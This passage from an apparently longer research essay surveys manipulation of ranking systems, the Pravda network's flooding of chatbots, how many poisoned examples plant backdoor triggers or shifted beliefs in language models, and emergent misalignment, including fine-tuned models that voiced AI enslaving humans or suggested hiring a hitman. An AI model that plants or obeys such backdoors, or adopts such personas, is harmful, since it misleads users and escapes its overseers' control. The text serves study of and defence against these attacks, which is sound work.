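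Gyöngyi and colleagues describe two ways in which good sites end up linking to bad ones. Spammers post links on unmoderated message boards, and they set up useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, that also contain hidden links to spam. TrustRank discounts link farms well, but it amplifies the effect of a link from a good page. In the paper's seven-page example, a single such link gave a spam page a trust score of 0.13, slightly more than one of the good pages received.

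Something similar can happen with recommendations. Many shops recommend products by finding customers whose past ratings resemble yours and looking at what else they liked. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, showed that these "nearest neighbor" methods can be highly susceptible to manipulation. A fake account that resembles the right customers can influence recommendations far more than an average account. A class of methods they call linear, in which fake ratings shift a prediction roughly in proportion to their share of the data, were relatively robust. Whether a manipulator needs many accounts therefore depends partly on which method the system's designer chooses.

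Resnick and Sami's 2007 influence limiter, described in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, goes further by capping the damage that fake accounts can do without trying to identify them. Whenever someone rates an item, the system records how much the rating changed its prediction for a given customer. If the customer later rates the same item, the system can check whether the change made the prediction better or worse. Raters who improve predictions earn credit, and the system limits each rater's influence on the next item so that they can do no more harm than the credit they have earned plus a small allowance, c/n.

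Let n be the number of fake accounts the designer wants the system to withstand, and c the total damage the designer will accept. If n is 1,000 and c is 10 units of prediction error, a new account can do at most 0.01 units of harm. An attacker can build up an account's credit with 0.5 units of helpful ratings and then do 0.51 units of harm, but the net damage is still 0.01. A thousand such accounts can together do at most 10 units of net damage, even if no one finds out who owns them.

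This protection requires the system to ignore most of what honest newcomers say until they have earned some credit. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each genuine rater grows with log(n/c), and that no other design with the same protection can do fundamentally better in the worst case. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a robust system has to ignore every rater. Resnick and Sami measure only the immediate effect of each rating, so an attacker might do more damage by distorting later predictions. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, later developed a protocol with a similar aim, in which adding malicious users does very little damage.

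These designs enforce premise 1, since nobody can have much influence without either many accounts or a long record of being helpful. They also make premise 3 less important, because the cap works even if nobody is looking for the attacker.

### The Pravda network

A recent campaign aimed at chatbots relied on mass production, with no cap on each source's influence. The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, is a collection of news sites that spread pro-Russian propaganda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and does no original reporting. According to AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025), it had about 150 domains, covering 49 countries in dozens of languages, and published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

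Other counts of the sites differ somewhat. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, identified more than 180 suspected sites. The German broadcaster DW reports the group's estimate that 97 core domains and subdomains publish more than 10,000 articles a day. That is about 3.7 million a year, which agrees with the other figure for output.

The network appeared in April 2022, and VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. The sites posed as independent outlets but carried the same recycled material, and DW mentions awkward wording and typical errors in converting Cyrillic names to the Latin alphabet. The argument predicts this kind of pattern, but even a specialized agency took 22 months to expose the network, which kept publishing afterward.

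It did make countermeasures possible. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual language model whose developers removed the network's domains from its training data. They knew of no earlier developers who had filtered out Russian state propaganda this way. Filtering by domain catches every article on the listed sites, however well written, but misses copies elsewhere.

How much the network has achieved is less clear. According to the AI Incident Database, the company NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false narratives that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers. But NewsGuard chose subjects on which the network had been active, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda in general.

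The American Sunlight Project calls the apparent strategy "LLM grooming", in which the network floods the web so that its claims end up in the training data of large language models. On this view, chatbots repeat the claims because the network publishes so many pages. The alternative explanation is that chatbots repeat the claims because they find nothing else on the subject. Researchers call a subject with little or no reliable coverage a data void. If someone asks a chatbot with web search about an invented scandal in a small Ukrainian town, the only pages that mention it may come from the network that invented it.

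The two explanations differ in how many articles a manipulator needs. Ten planted articles make up 0.1 percent of the coverage if there are 9,990 honest ones, and 100 percent if there are none. In a data void, the other 3.6 million articles would add little.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Its researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects where they had found a data void. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 percent of its 128 relevant answers, and Mistral did so in 71 percent of its 128. Both models sometimes repeated the claims in their own voice, without context or rebuttal. These rates are about twice NewsGuard's, but the models and questions also differed, so the gap may have little to do with data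 voids.

Evidence also suggests that a single outlet can have a considerable effect. In July 2026, the think tank Demos analyzed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned Russian organization founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or reinforced the claims, another 31 percent used them without naming the source, and only 52 percent explicitly rebutted them. Demos also warned of false material placed on sites that only look credible, which chatbots with web search then treat as reliable. This tactic relies on apparent quality instead of quantity, much as one link from a popular site can replace thousands of spam pages.

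Both explanations may be partly right, and Lawfare treats data voids and deliberate flooding as separate causes of chatbot errors. A good test would compare how often the same chatbots repeat false claims about well-covered subjects and about obscure ones, using claims that the network had repeated equally often. If data voids explain most of the effect, a manipulator can change a chatbot's answers on one obscure subject with a few pages. A broad campaign covering thousands of subjects would still need many pages, because it would need some about each subject.

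### The condition for counting

The argument works for spam and fake accounts when effects add up and each source can contribute only a little. If no single link or vote can move a score by more than w, moving it by E takes at least E/w of them, and moving k scores by that much takes k times as many. To get more links or votes, the manipulator has to acquire more sources or use the same ones more heavily, and an investigator with access to the records can look for either.

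If one source can have a large influence, a single source may be enough, however many scores change. Training a language model doesn't guarantee that each example has only a small influence, so experiments have to determine how many poisoned examples are needed.

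## How many poisoned examples a broad change requires

Some attackers poison training data to make a model make more mistakes on everything. Others want to cause a wrong answer on one case, such as a single photograph, or to plant a backdoor. Premise 1 implies that the first goal takes far more poisoned examples than the others. That is often true, but the number needed seems to depend less on how many behaviors change than on how strongly the new behavior conflicts with the clean data.

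### Canceling the pull of the clean data

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its training examples. Each example has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss on that example would change if each weight rose slightly. Training settles when the gradients of all the examples average to zero, since no small change to the weights would then reduce the loss.

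Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, used this fact to work out which models an attacker can produce by adding data. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular set of weights, w. The clean data normally pull the weights away from w, so the poisoned examples have to pull back equally hard. If the attacker adds ε poisoned examples for every clean one, the condition is

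g(μ) + ε × g(ν) = 0,

where g(μ) is the average gradient of the clean examples at w, and g(ν) is the average gradient of the poisoned ones.

In some models, a single example can pull only so hard. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The sum gives each example a margin, t, which is positive if the model puts the example in the category its label names and larger if the model is more confident. A poisoned example's pull in support of w is t/(1 + e^t). This peaks at about 0.28, when t is about 1.28, and then shrinks again, because an example that the target model already fits very well has little left to teach. The peak is a mathematical constant, W(1/e), so the smallest workable amount of poison, as a fraction of the clean data, is

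τ = max(⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / W(1/e), 0).

The term ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ measures how strongly the clean data counteract w. It is the sum of the products of each weight and the matching entry in the clean gradient. If it is 0.05, τ is 0.05/0.28, or about 0.18. With 10,000 clean examples, the attacker then needs at least about 1,800 poisoned ones, however they are designed.

The clean-data term tends to grow as the target model gets more of the clean examples wrong. If the target model is equally confident about all of them, with margins of 1 or −1, and gets a share q wrong, the term is about q − 0.27. The attacker then needs poison equal to 18 percent of the clean data if the model gets 32 percent wrong, 83 percent if it gets half wrong, and about 260 percent if it gets everything wrong. So a broader change does take more poison here, as premise 1 requires. But if q is below 27 percent, the threshold is zero,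 and any amount of poison can work if the poisoned examples are extreme enough.

Least-squares regression, which predicts a number instead of a category, has no threshold for any target. An example's influence grows with the model's error on it, so one extreme example can outweigh any amount of clean data. An average is the simplest case. If 1,000 house sales average $300,000, a single fake sale at $300.6 million raises the average to $600,000. The attacker has altered very little data, but anyone who sorts the list by price will find the fake. If the developer discards sales above $3 million, the attacker needs 125 fakes to reach the same average. As with links and votes, premise 1 holds only if something limits each example's influence.

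For neural networks, reaching the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. Lu and colleagues compared two ways of damaging a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. An existing poisoning attack that added 3 percent poisoned data changed the network's weights by 74 percent of their overall size and lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points. Directly editing the weights changed them by only 50 percent but lowered accuracy by 25 points.

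Part of this gap arose because the poisoning attack was weak. A stronger attack, which the researchers built around the cancellation condition, caused a drop of 9.6 points with 3 percent poison and 20 points with 10 percent. Its effect came within a point of the direct edit's only when there was about as much poison as clean data. When the researchers kept the poisoned images within the normal brightness range, the drop at 3 percent poison shrank from 9.6 points to 5.9.

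The limit therefore comes from having to work through training data. The size of the weight change doesn't explain it, because the researchers did far more damage with a smaller change when they edited the weights directly. Someone who can edit the weights doesn't face this limit, so premise 1 can be true of an outsider who plants web pages but false of an employee with that access.

### Proven minimums

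Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, found a minimum in a different way, by comparing models' total losses. If training always picks the model with the lowest total loss, the attacker's target has to beat every rival. It starts with a deficit, because it fits the clean data worse than the clean model does. Each poisoned example can reduce that deficit by at most some fixed amount, namely the largest possible difference between the two models' losses on one example. Apart from a correction for the penalty that training puts on large weights, the attacker needs at least

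(deficit on the clean data) / (largest gain per poisoned example).

If the deficit is 1,000 and the largest gain is 5, the bound is 200 examples. It applies to attackers who can add data but not remove any. It also assumes that training finds the lowest-loss model exactly, which is reasonable for simple linear classifiers but not for neural networks.

Suya and colleagues also designed an attack and compared it with this minimum on two tasks: telling handwritten 1s from 7s (13,007 training images) and telling dogs from fish (1,800).

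| Task | Error rate the attack aimed for | Poisoned examples used | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s and 7s | 5% | 1,737 | 874 |
| 1s and 7s | 10% | 5,458 | 3,850 |
| 1s and 7s | 15% | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| Dogs and fish | 10% | 32 | 15 |
| Dogs and fish | 20% | 89 | 45 |
| Dogs and fish | 30% | 169 | 83 |

Within each task, causing more errors took more poisoned examples. Across tasks, a higher error target did not always take more. Aiming for 30 percent errors on dogs and fish took poison equal to 9 percent of the clean data, while aiming for 5 percent errors on the digits took 13 percent. A narrow goal can also require many poisoned examples. In a dataset about people's incomes, making a classifier wrong about one group of low earners took 1,866 poisoned examples, equal to 12 percent of the clean data, and the proven minimum was 1,667.

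*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of the same researchers, examined why tasks differ so much. With 3 percent poison, the strongest known attacks raised the error rate by 2.4 points for 1s and 7s, 8 points for dogs and fish, and 32 points for Enron emails. The damage was greater when the two categories lay close together relative to their spread, and when the poisoned examples could be more extreme. In a hypothetical test that allowed pixels ten times brighter than any real image, the increase for 1s and 7s was 15.6 points. An investigator who knows only how much data an attacker altered therefore can't tell how broad the damage will be.

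### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a more general rule. Suppose the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify a particular input correctly. The paper conjectures that an attacker can then ruin that prediction by changing roughly N/n examples in a training set of N, whatever defense the developer uses. If N is a million and n is 1,000, the attacker needs to change about 1,000 examples, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that a random sample of n examples would then contain about one poisoned example on average, so the learner couldn't rely on getting n clean ones.

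The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows how the clean data are distributed and can remove examples as well as add them. Wang and colleagues proved it in several simplified settings. Two of these show how differently the breadth of a behavioral change can affect the number of poisoned examples it requires.

In one setting, the learner has to memorize unrelated facts. If 100 facts appear equally often in 100,000 training examples, each appears about 1,000 times, so the attacker has to change on the order of 1,000 examples to corrupt one fact and about ten times as many to corrupt ten. In the other setting, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to learn each group's name. With 100 groups and 100,000 examples, the attacker again has to change on the order of 1,000 examples, but this changes the answer for every member of a group, such as every photograph of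 a dog that anyone submits.

The conjecture covers only one input at a time. Suya and colleagues argued in 2023 that adding up its doses across inputs may exaggerate the danger of broad attacks, because poison that works on one input may not work on another. For a standard set of 50,000 training images, the best defense of the kind the conjecture supports can't guarantee that any prediction is correct once an attacker has altered 250 images. Yet the best known broad attack, with six times as many poisoned images, lowered an undefended model's accuracy only from 95 percent to 81 percent. Better attacks may exist, but the researchers doubted that any could reduce accuracy to zero with 250 poisoned images.

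### Why a trigger costs so little

The experiment with 250 malicious documents, mentioned earlier, looks very different from these results. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

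The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but required almost the same number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in fine-tuning, when a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution of the poisoned examples.

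The earlier bounds suggest another reason. A backdoored model fits the clean data about as well as a clean model does, because the trigger never appears there. The poisoned examples therefore have almost no loss of fit to offset, and there only need to be enough of them for the model to learn the association. That number depends little on the amount of clean text. The bounds aren't proven for language models, but this reasoning should still roughly apply.

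These results show that a tiny alteration can have enormous reach, but not that it can change a model's behavior broadly. The models behaved normally without the trigger. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviors need more poisoned data, and they didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive realistic fine-tuning.

### Changing beliefs without a trigger

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned one set of models to give false or biased answers to 100 comparisons, half about products and half about facts. For example, a model might learn that HP printers are better than Epson's, or that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The poison involved no trigger, so any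 user could encounter its effects. After fine-tuning, the poisoned models still leaned toward the planted answers on questions they hadn't seen in training.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the training data, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Spread evenly over 100 comparisons, that is about a million tokens each. This amount was enough to change beliefs, but the minimum could be much lower. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller doses only for a gibberish backdoor, which survived fine-tuning at 0.001 percent.

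Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) supplied some of the missing measurements in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They gave each model poison about one pair of companies, such as Citroën and Renault, and measured how much more often it preferred the company the poison favored on held-out questions than a clean model of the same size did. The table gives this difference in percentage points before fine-tuning.

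| Model size | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 |

For the largest model, 0.001 percent is about 520,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents. An untriggered preference can therefore start to shift with roughly the amount of poison needed to plant a simple backdoor. The shift is only partial, though, and a hundred times as much poison less than doubled it.

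The number of poisoned tokens may matter more than their share of the data, as with triggers. The 65-million-parameter model, with 0.01 percent of its data poisoned, and the 709-million-parameter model, with 0.001 percent, both trained on somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model's dataset had 11 times as much text. Other pairs match less well. With 500,000 to 600,000 poisoned tokens, the 150-million model's preferences shifted by 16 points and the 1.3-billion model's by 11.

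A likely explanation is that ordinary web text contains few direct comparisons of Citroën and Renault, so the poisoned examples again have little clean data to overcome. If so, an obscure comparison is the training-data equivalent of a data void. Persuading a model that Paris is in Germany should take far more poisoned examples, because a vast number of clean documents contradict that claim.

How much of the shift reaches users is uncertain. After fine-tuning on clean data, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's shift fell to between 2.3 and 3.3 points, depending on the dose, which is hard to distinguish from noise with 20 held-out questions per pair. Graf and colleagues found that larger models generally retained less of the shift. But Zhang and colleagues found lasting changes in models of up to 7 billion parameters, using less poison per comparison than Graf and colleagues' highest dose. The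 two teams used different fine-tuning data and poison formats, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

### Breadth, damage and complexity

Other work from 2026 measures how the dose grows with something close to breadth. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied damage to a language model's general ability to predict clean text. They used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, because they wanted to lower overall quality. The damage roughly followed the formula

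damage ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the share of poison and C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training.

In the simplest theory, the exponent a is 2, because a little poison moves the weights only a little, and a small move away from the best weights for clean text hardly affects the loss. A tenth of the poison would then do only a hundredth of the damage, which would make broad sabotage with small doses very ineffective. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that weren't whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. They attribute this to rare but informative examples in the clean data, which the simple theory handles badly. In one of their simplified models, a can be as low as 0.6 when such examples are common enough, and a tenth of the poison would then still do a quarter of the damage.

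A complex behavior can require more poisoned data than a simple one, even if almost no user would see it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes triggered misbehavior in models that carry out tasks as agents. In a 4-billion-parameter model, 0.1 percent poison made the trigger work on about 20 percent of test prompts, given 32 attempts at each. At 0.01 percent, it worked on at most 1.4 percent, although 0.01 percent of that model's training data is 10 million tokens, 24 times as many as in the 250 documents. The result comes from one training run per dose, but it is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found when they tried and failed to plant a trigger for harmful answers at 0.1 percent. Their models couldn't write a coherent harmful answer even without the trigger. Planting even a narrow loyalty has also taken more examples than planting a fixed trigger.

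The length of the planted output also affects how often an attack succeeds. In *PoisonForge* (2026), fine-tuning attacks with ten poisoned examples succeeded 34 percent of the time when the planted output was 100 words long, but 11 percent of the time when it was 1,000 words. In the same experiments, when the planted content was a year, the models learned to insert years in general. The ten examples contained seven different years, but the models produced 39 different years on average.

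Adding clean data doesn't always weaken poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to answer Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, one model learned the habit from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the habit's peak rate stayed between 42 and 62 percent however many clean examples the researchers added, up to 400,000. Another model didn't learn the habit from 15,000 poisoned examples alone, but did learn it from poisoned and clean examples together. In such cases, the poisoned share of a dataset is a poor predictor of how strongly the model's behavior will change.

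None of these experiments varies breadth while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would plant one brand preference, then ten, then a hundred, and find the smallest dose that works for each number. If the preferences are unrelated, like the memorized facts in the lethal dose proof, the dose should grow roughly in proportion to their number. If a single rule covers them all, such as always favoring the French company, planting a hundred might take only slightly more poisoned examples than planting a few. The second possibility is serious because fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example has made models behave badly on many unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

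## How a small change can alter many behaviors

Researchers first saw emergent misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole. In one example, the user wants a function that copies a file, and the assistant's version also lets everyone on the computer change the copy. The assistant never mentions the hole to the user, who has said nothing about security.

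The model learned from the examples to write insecure code, and did so for more than 80 percent of new requests. Its answers on subjects unrelated to code also changed. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what someone who has had enough of their husband should do. Some of its answers suggested hiring a hitman or said that AI should enslave humans. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. Twenty percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 percent for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero for weaker models.

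In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause the effect, so training on code isn't enough to produce it. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but it didn't become broadly malicious either. The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually still refused openly harmful requests.

In the third control, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The broad misalignment didn't appear. This is a problem for premise 1, because the two datasets had the same number of examples and the same flawed code, yet only one changed the model's behavior broadly. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters, since secretly adding a vulnerability to someone's program is malicious, while writing one on request is helpful.

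### Ninety harmless facts

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a December 2025 paper by some of the same researchers, describes an even stranger effect from a smaller dataset. After they fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species, it began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. For instance, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention (abstract quoted in Schneier on Security, *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, 2026).

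Researchers wrote 90 harmless facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact identified him, but after fine-tuning on all of them, a model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

Many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose each fact is only 1.2 times as likely to describe Hitler as to describe somebody else. If the facts are independent, all 90 multiply the odds that the speaker is Hitler by 1.2^90, or about 13 million. A reviewer who checks one example at a time sees only a factor of 1.2 each time.

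In a third experiment, the researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. It had inferred both the trigger and the behavior from its existing knowledge of the films.

The Hitler experiment, which Roger cited against Kwon, supports Roger's view that a small amount of data can select a character that pretraining has already built.

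### Turning up an existing direction

The leading explanation is that pretraining leaves a model with internal directions that each control many behaviors, and fine-tuning only has to strengthen one of them. Pretraining text contains many villains, and predicting their lines well requires representing what kind of person is speaking.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a direction in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which broke the model's activations down into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They measured each feature's activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad examples, and took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

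The steering uses the equation from earlier:

h′ = h + αv.

Here v is the feature's direction. The strongest feature, which the researchers call a "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

The vector v is tiny compared with the model. In Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, v contains 5,120 numbers, or one for every 6.25 million weights. The operator adds the same 5,120 numbers whether the user asks about marriage, money or world government. They affect the answers on all these subjects because later layers already respond to the direction of v.

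Steering can have a larger effect than fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and between 17 and 35 percent of their answers to the standard questions became misaligned. Steering one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, with a single feature raised the rate to 62 percent. That is the best result from about 30 candidate features per model at several strengths, so it probably overstates the method's effect somewhat. But the choice of feature matters, since 50 randomly chosen features per model, tested on three of the models, produced average misalignment rates of 0.2 percent or less.

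Only a fifth of the candidate features caused misalignment, and those that fine-tuning had strengthened most were no more likely to do so than the others. The three strongest features in one model each produced a different kind of bad answer, including megalomania and rigid views about gender. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that fine-tuning on bad examples also weakens other features, and that strengthening some of these again can realign a model. So several features seem to control misalignment, and some of them suppress it.

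Directions like these also exist for behavior that isn't harmful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", which researchers can extract automatically from a plain description of a character trait. A positive α amplifies the trait, a negative α suppresses it, and the effect grows steadily with the size of α.

Training tends to move a model's weights in a direction the examples share, because their effects in that direction add up. Suppose each of 6,000 examples pushes the weights by one unit, and a tenth of that push is toward a malicious character while the rest is peculiar to the example. The shared parts add up to 600 units. The rest point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √6,000, or 77. The shared part, though small in each example, ends up nearly eight times as large as everything else combined. Real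 training is more complicated, since the pushes shrink as the model learns, but a small effect shared by many examples can still outweigh what is specific to each.

Results from reinforcement learning fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers in one field at a time, and misalignment again spread to other subjects. A reward is one number per answer, which conveys far less than a written example. The researchers took this as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

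### When the broad change is the cheaper one

If a model already has a malicious direction, training can make it write insecure code either by strengthening that direction, which affects all its behavior, or by building a new mechanism that affects only its code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, investigated what determines which of these happens.

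They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 insecure-code examples in two ways: by training a rank-32 low-rank adapter, and by full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. They then asked each model Betley and colleagues' eight questions, collected 800 answers per model, and counted those that were both coherent and misaligned.

The adapter produced broad misalignment in 3.4 percent of answers, compared with 0.3 percent for full fine-tuning. Four repetitions of each method showed the same difference. So did a version of the model without assistant training, where the rates were 1.8 percent for the adapter and 0.06 percent for full fine-tuning. Adapters trained on secure code had much lower rates, but with full fine-tuning, the results for secure and insecure code were indistinguishable.

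Full fine-tuning might have looked safer only because the model answered many questions with code, which doesn't count as misaligned. To test this, the researchers prompted a related coding model to reason step by step, which raised the share of answers in prose from about 26 percent to 90 percent. The share of coherent prose answers that were misaligned stayed below 2 percent.

Next, they varied the adapter's rank.

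| Adapter rank | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of prose answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

A rank-64 adapter contains 64 times as many numbers as a rank-1 adapter, but it had an eighth of the broad effect. It also learned the narrow task better, though the figures for insecure code are noisy. Premise 1 instead predicts that larger alterations go with broader effects.

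The mathematics of adapters suggests why. At rank 1, the tables B and A shrink to a single column b and a single row a. For an input x, the adapter then adds

b × (a · x)

to the original table's output. The direction b is the same for every input, and only the amount, a · x, varies. To confine the effect to code, training has to find an a that gives nearly zero for everything else. That may be possible, but a higher rank leaves more room to treat different inputs differently.

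Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so training uses the malicious direction that is already there. They tested whether moving the activations in that direction would help the model predict the training examples. Before fine-tuning, it reduced the loss on insecure code somewhat faster than on secure code (slopes of −0.52 and −0.37), while a random direction made almost no difference. After full fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was only −0.004, so moving in the malicious direction barely helped, apparently because the model now had a dedicated mechanism.

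In this case, the broad change used few directions, and keeping the change narrow took more capacity. Using few directions is different from moving the weights a short distance. When the researchers penalized full fine-tuning for moving the weights far from their original values, broad misalignment never exceeded about 1.1 percent, even with a penalty strong enough to stop the model from learning to write insecure code at all.

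Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the narrow solution is hard to reach with adapters. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would let the model learn the advice equally well without becoming as broadly misaligned. On their larger question sets, the biggest advantage of any run was two to five points on a 100-point scale.

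### Moving the direction into another model

Fine-tuning changes many things at once, so activity along a direction could increase with misalignment without causing it. Drake and Eberstadt therefore changed activations along that direction alone. They calculated the direction, v, as the difference between one model's average activations on misaligned answers and on aligned answers. They then added v to the activations of a second model that shared only its pretraining with the first.

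On average, 2.83 percent of the second model's answers were misaligned (roughly 23 out of 800), compared with about 1.1 percent (roughly 9 out of 800) for a random direction of the same length. The effect appeared on all eight questions, and a direction for ordinary positive or negative sentiment didn't produce it.

The average comes from three separately trained source models. The researchers excluded a fourth because it gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to calculate a direction. This exclusion is reasonable, but it limits the result to cases in which fine-tuning had already produced a noticeable effect. Within that limit, the result is good evidence that 5,120 numbers can transfer some of the broad change from one model to another.

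### Where the pattern breaks down

Full fine-tuning doesn't always keep a change narrow. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same model on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice, about 22 percent of its answers to the general questions were misaligned, compared with about 1 percent after training on good advice. They hypothesize that harmful advice is already close to general malice in the model's internal representations, so the model learns both together even when capacity is plentiful. Their direct measurements of this distance were weak.

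Premise 1 fits the medical case better. When the researchers kept only the strongest few directions of the weight change, much of the broad misalignment disappeared, and it returned as they restored more directions. So this broad effect depended on a complex change to the weights, though the data was still a few thousand examples on one subject.

The malicious direction also explained only part of the misalignment. Removing it from the finished model's activations cut misalignment only from about 21 to 10 percent. In a smaller model, steering away from that direction during training raised misalignment from 24 to 50 percent. The researchers think training compensated by pushing harder toward it.

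The table's figures come from one run per rank, and the results also depend heavily on the model. In Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2 percent at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. Gemma-2-27B learned to write about twice as much insecure code, but its broad misalignment rose only from 0.5 to 1.7 percent, which could be chance. Drake and Eberstadt point out that full fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, which is the reverse of their main result.

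The effects of a small change also depend on the model's earlier training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure-code fine-tuning, applied to versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining, made some versions more misaligned and others slightly safer.

According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), an earlier round of fine-tuning can also make the effects of a later round spread more widely, even when the two rounds teach different behaviors. An investigator who has only the later round's data therefore can't tell how broad its effects will be.

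### How broad is broad?

Critics question whether these effects are broad. In the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with Betley and colleagues' paper, one referee objected to the small number of test questions. On 48 further questions fixed in advance, misalignment was around 3 percent or less for every model except GPT-4o. The headline rates come from the original eight questions, which are more likely to elicit extreme answers than most things people ask a chatbot.

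Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this criticism. They graded answers for harmlessness, with 100 meaning completely harmless. The models they trained on risky financial advice averaged about 48 on the original questions and their variants, but about 68 on 200 questions of the kind people commonly ask. So the original questions make the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, but answers to ordinary questions were often harmful too. They call the misalignment "broad (yet uneven)". Questions whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also tended to shift in more similar ways.

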